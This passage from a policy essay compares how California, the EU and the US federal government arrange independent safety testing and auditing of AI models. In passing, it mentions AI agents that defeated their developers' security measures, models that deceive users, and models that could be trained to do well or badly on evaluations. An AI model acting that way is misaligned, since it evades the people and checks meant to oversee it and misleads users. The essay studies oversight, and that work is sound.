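- It must report each year on its methods and on changes to its funding, but the law doesn't require it to publish what it found.

A developer might still want an assessment, because courts may consider an audit that meets the state's standards when someone sues over harm from an AI system. But the developer can choose the assessor and agree with it on what the audit will examine. The law therefore lacks two of the reforms that together made auditors in Gujarat more truthful: random assignment of auditors and payment from a central pool.

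An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The final law has no commission, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). After that date, only registered auditors may sell audits of whether an AI system's controls meet state law. An auditor may not seek a job with a company while taking part in its audit, or audit a company in which it has an interest likely to impair its judgment. Earlier versions also barred an auditor from working for the company for 12 months before and after the audit, but those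 bans are not in the digest of the final version. The auditor must give its report to the company, so customers may depend on the company to pass it on.

On 18 September, nine days after signing SB 813, California Governor Newsom went further by issuing *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited AI agents that had defeated their developers' security measures. Four outside experts then advised the state on stronger rules. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that one proposal before them was to require independent evaluators inside AI companies.

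The resulting report, published on 18 November, recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Developers would no longer decide when testing happens, and models would be tested before the public can use them. Any other effects would depend on who chooses and pays the testers.

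The legislature has not enacted these recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation. Becerra said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). On 7 December, Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) reported on the Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

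### The European Union

The EU's AI Act makes developers test their own models but lets the European Commission test them too. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make the model misbehave. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model itself to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

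The European Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model and demand access to it, including its source code, by a deadline the Commission sets. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission therefore decides what to test, when and by whom, which no Californian law yet allows an overseer to do. But the EU AI Act's duties apply to models placed on the EU market, so a model that a company uses only internally may fall outside them.

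Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its chapter on safety agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models in addition to their own staff. There are two exceptions:

- The developer can show that the model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full process.
- The developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

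Both exceptions are sensible, since retesting a slightly smaller version of a safe model would waste scarce evaluators' time, but they leave the first decision to the developer. A company that offered evaluators two weeks' access on strict terms might find none willing to accept and then qualify for the second exception. The main safeguard is that signatories must give the AI Office a detailed report on each model, so officials can question a company's reasons. The public gets at most a summary of that report.

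### The federal order and its secret benchmarks

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme in which the government chooses the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process. National security agencies build classified benchmarks of a model's hacking ability. If a model passes a classified threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive the model.

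The scheme takes the choice of test away from the developer, who also can't easily train a model to do well or badly on unseen questions. But it covers only one hazard, hacking, so a model could fall below the threshold and still deceive its users or help someone make a biological weapon.

The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards and decides which models meet them. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside could catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, assess the standards. It also proposes that another agency publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

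The wider framework for these reviews is also unpublished. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked the president to release it. The signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the right-leaning Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some parts might need to stay secret, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that a framework shared only with the largest AI companies could give those companies an advantage over smaller rivals. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information (2026).

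As in Delhi, whether the overseen party controls coverage depends on who is overseeing whom. The government judges AI companies using secret benchmarks, so the companies don't control coverage. But when the public judges how well the government is protecting it, the government is the overseen party, and it controls what was tested and what anyone else learns. If officials announced that a model was safe, nobody outside the government could tell how thoroughly they had tested it.

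### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic also made promises to the White House in an accord they signed in September 2026, which had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates they have since agreed to.

| What each company promised | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
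| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt basic in-house standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and keep its promise even if the auditor did nothing for a year. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the company must hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor might check. Those standards are internal, so the company can decide both what is checked and what counts as passing. The listed commitments don't specify which models the auditor may see or whether it can publish anything.

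The accord could still do some good. Each of the six companies will have an outsider who can see some of its safety work, and will find it harder to refuse access that a competitor has granted.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Subject of the tests | Version and timing | Who tests | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (law) | Catastrophic risk, by the developer's methods and thresholds | New or substantially modified models, by release; internal use every three months or on the developer's schedule | The developer, with outsiders if it chooses | The framework and summaries, with redactions |
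| SB 813 and AB 1405 (law, but no duty to hire an auditor) | Whatever the company and auditor agree | Whatever they agree | An auditor the company can choose and pay | Who the auditors are and how they work, but not necessarily their findings |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 (law) | Compliance or systemic risk | Models on the EU market, when the AI Office has grounds | The AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | No duty to publish results |
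| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Systemic risk | Before release and afterwards | The developer and evaluators it appoints, with two exceptions | A summary at most |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Hacking ability | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | Federal agencies | Neither the benchmarks nor the threshold |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No listed requirement | Hire by 31 December 2026, with no date to finish | An auditor the company hires | No listed requirement |

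### Bills in Congress

Three federal proposals, none of them law, would give the government more control. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reported on 4 December that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer could face a ban without knowing in advance exactly what it had to achieve.

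Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That would give the company a reason to test even when it fears the result. But on its own, this approval would come too late to affect how the company uses the model internally.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would not need an invitation to return, so they would not face the pressure that led METR to accept companies' terms. They could still miss a model that nobody told them about. The draft would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others, which gives companies a reason to look for dangers themselves. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

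The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Bills it has not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Objections to stronger rules

Cost is the most concrete objection. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which analyses an early version of the auditor registry, reported that the state agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year. Keeping a list of auditors is much simpler than testing models, so a state that did its own testing could expect to pay more. The bill recovers some of the money through registration fees, and a testing body could likewise charge developers without letting them choose the tester. Another objection is delay. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that its outside assessors would add time, but considers this manageable because the research centres already have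 secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts.

Governments may also lack the staff to do the work. California has given itself until 2028 to write criteria for verifiers and until 2029 to register auditors, while leading developers release new models every few months. An overseer with strong powers but little capacity could do harm by approving models it had barely examined, and New York City's hiring law has shown how little a rule achieves when the responsible department misses most of the problems. This is a good argument for starting with a few powers that need little staff, such as requiring a developer to state which checkpoint it tested.

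The case for secrecy is harder to dismiss, because a published benchmark could end up in a model's training data, and a published account of what a model can hack could help criminals. But an exam board can publish its syllabus and marking rules while keeping the questions secret. A government could similarly name the hazards it tests for, the version of the model it tests and the official who makes the decision. ARI asks for roughly this in its letter.

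Political misuse is the most serious objection, because it grows with the overseer's control over coverage. A government that chose the tests could delay a model from a company it disliked, or give a friendly company's model only the tests it was likely to pass. The American government has already shown that it can stop a release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The executive order issued ten days earlier had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The episode doesn't establish a political motive, but because the criteria are secret, outsiders cannot check whether officials would have treated Anthropic's competitors the same way.

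If one body set the standards, another ran the tests and a third decided on release, a biased decision would require all three to cooperate or would leave a visible disagreement. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists suggests would only partly guard against bias, because they are independent of AI companies but work for the Defense Department, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. A congressional committee or a court with access to the classified results could compare how the government had treated different companies.
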